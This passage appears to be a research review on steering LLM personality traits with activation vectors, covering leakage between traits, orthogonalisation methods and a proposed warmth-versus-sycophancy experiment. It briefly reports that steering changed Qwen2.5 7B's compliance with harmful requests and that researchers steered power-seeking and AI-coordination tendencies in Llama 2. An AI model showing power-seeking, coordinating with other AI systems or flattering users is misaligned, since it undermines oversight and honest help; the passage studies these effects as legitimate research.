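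They summarise the side effects in a leakage score, λ. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation, across the steps, between the score of the steered trait i and the score of another trait j. Let Mᵢⱼ be the average of this correlation when steering towards trait i and when steering away from it. Then

λ = average of |Mᵢⱼ| over all pairs with i ≠ j

The score was 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 1.7B, 0.6 in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, and 0.4 in Qwen3 8B.

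Blas and colleagues describe λ as the amount other traits move per unit of steering, but it is based on correlations, which don't measure how far scores move. If the steered trait climbs from 2 to 5 while another rises steadily from 3.0 to 3.1, their correlation is 1. The researchers left out any trait whose score did not change roughly in a straight line (R² below 0.75). Any two scores that pass this filter must have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so λ can fall below 0.5 only when the correlations for steering towards and away from a trait partly cancel. The values show that other traits often move steadily with the target, not that they move far. Blas and colleagues report that steering affected the target trait most.

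PERSONA does report how far traits move, and it makes the best case that they can be separated. Feng and colleagues held an "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength and varied a "compassionate" vector. Each unit of the compassionate vector moved agreeableness by about 5.3 points out of 100 and extraversion by only 0.6. Their vectors also combined predictably. The first three columns of scores below are for the traits named, and the "careless" vector was never active:

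| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Adding both vectors together raised each target trait almost as much as its own vector did alone. Carelessness rose by 8.4 points, exactly the sum of the two vectors' separate side effects. At full strength, the nervous vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18 per cent as much.

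This is good evidence that some traits can be combined with small, predictable side effects. It is weaker evidence that trait vectors are nearly independent in general, because the detailed independence test covered only one pair of traits. Agreeableness also started at 91 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. Many of the vectors were far from perpendicular: the cosine was 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". Calm and dependable both scored above 90 before steering, so steering one could hardly have raised the other's score.

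Trait scores can also miss side effects on other behaviour. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B harmful requests designed to test its safety training, it complied with 25.3 per cent without steering, 29.8 per cent when they made it more inventive, and 20.5 per cent when they made it more consistent.

### Forcing the vectors apart

If overlapping vectors cause the problem, removing the overlap might solve it. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, tried this with the Big Five personality traits. Their extraversion and openness vectors had a cosine of 0.68, and their agreeableness and neuroticism vectors had one of −0.55. In four models, three dimensions captured 93 to 96 per cent of the variation among the five vectors. This is less striking than it sounds, because three dimensions would capture 75 per cent even if the five vectors were perpendicular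 and equal in length, once their average is subtracted.

Bhandari and colleagues report a "substantial drop" in steering when they made all five vectors perpendicular, but they give no figure. They decided instead to separate only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suspect that traits share some meaning the model needs, and that removing it pushes activations into regions the model doesn't normally use.

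Some of the loss is also geometric. If we remove the component that the openness vector shares with the extraversion vector and restore its original length, a push along the new vector moves the original openness reading only 73 per cent as far as an equal push along the old one. Whether the missing part belongs to openness or is contamination from extraversion depends on how we define openness, which the geometry doesn't determine.

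Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, kept the original vectors and changed how far to push along each. They write an activation vector as

x = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r

where u₁ and u₂ are the trait vectors and r is the part at right angles to both. They then set z₁ and z₂ to chosen values instead of adding a fixed amount. An activation that already shows a trait strongly therefore gets a smaller push.

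An experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat tested tendencies such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, whose vectors had cosine similarities of 0.62 to 0.87. As the strength of one trait changed, the other trait's score had a standard deviation of 1.51 with ordinary addition and 0.83 with the new method, which sets trait values in shared coordinates. Most of the gain seems to come from setting values instead of adding. Setting each trait separately, without the shared coordinates, gave standard deviations of 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last. The shared coordinates mainly remove this dependence on order.

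The method did less well with warmth and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The goal was a model that is warm but not sycophantic:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, added | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, with shared coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth, and the new method recovered less than half of what was lost. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute this to the examples used to build the vectors. Hardly any of them were warm without also being sycophantic, and changing coordinates can't add the missing information.

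Another approach is to train the vectors in sequence. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains each Big Five vector while accounting for the changes that earlier vectors have made, and reports that this reduces interference between traits.

### Which traits steer, and which combine?

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, July 2026) mapped 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, "steerable" if it started low and rose with steering, and "intractable" if it started low and stayed there.

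| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5 |

The second row leaves out "evil" because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to build the vector. Steering most affected exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and sycophancy. Traits that both models already showed by default, such as patience and empathy, barely changed.

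Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, applying both traits at full strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, both fell by more than 20 points out of 100 compared with steering each alone. All 40 of those pairs were among the 120 in which both traits were steerable. No pair with a natural trait failed this way, perhaps because the model shows natural traits with little steering.

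These results suggest that trait vectors don't act independently. However, adding two full-strength vectors at right angles produces a vector 1.4 times as long as either one, so some of the failures may come from the greater length. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors. They also scored only the two traits in each pair, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other 17 changed.

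*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a direction for each combination of traits instead of assuming that single-trait vectors add up. It then measures how much of each direction the single-trait vectors explain.

### Why do traits move together?

The vector itself may represent more than one trait. The warmth and sycophancy experiment is the clearest case, because its examples rarely separated the two traits. If this is the cause, examples that separate them more often should reduce the side effect.

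Alternatively, the model may have learned from human writing that certain traits go together, so that later layers add one whenever the other is present. Feng and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for their overlapping vectors, suggesting that text often describes calm people as dependable and outgoing people as careless. But the cosine between two vectors can't show whether the model has learned to link the traits or a vector itself mixes them. The model writes the contrasting answers itself, so if it has learned the stereotype, its "calm" answers will also sound dependable, and the subtraction will put both traits into the vector.

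The Big Five results also count against the simplest version of this idea, that models copy the structure of human personality. In one well-known account, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to occur together in people, as do extraversion and openness. None of the 13 models showed all the expected links. Agreeableness and conscientiousness were linked as expected in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness in only one. The links that models do show may still come from stereotypes in text, which need not match how traits occur together in real people.

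Finally, the measures may be too crude to separate the traits, as with Yap's autonomy and deference scores. The choice of measure can also change whether a model appears to have a trait. Zeng and colleagues classed "autonomous" as a default in both their models, based on written answers about how to handle a task, but Yap's agent, a larger and newer Qwen model, mostly asked the user what to do. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions that change a model's reports about its own risk-taking are largely separate from those that change its choices. A questionnaire and a behavioural test could therefore disagree about whether two traits moved together.

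An experiment on warmth and sycophancy could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would collect equal numbers of four kinds of answer: warm and agreeing, warm and disagreeing, cold and agreeing, and cold and disagreeing. They would compute a balanced warmth vector by subtracting the average for the cold answers from the average for the warm ones. Agreement would cancel out because it is equally common in both groups. For comparison, they would also build a warmth vector in the usual way and draw random vectors of the same length.

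Warmth and sycophancy would need separate tests. Judges could rate warmth on questions that give the model nothing to agree with, and researchers could measure sycophancy by how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Researchers would also have a single judge score both traits from the same answers, as many studies do now.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The usual vector raises sycophancy, but the balanced one does not | A mixed vector |
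| Both vectors raise sycophancy on the separate test | A link or overlap inside the model |
| Sycophancy rises only when one judge scores both traits | A crude measure |
| Random vectors raise sycophancy just as much | General disruption |

If the balanced vector still raised sycophancy, researchers could test whether the link came from the training text by training two small models on stories about invented characters. Warmth and sycophancy would occur independently in the first model's stories and usually occur together in the second's. If steering warmth raised sycophancy only in the second model, the text would be the cause. If it raised sycophancy equally in both, overlap between the two directions would be a more likely cause.
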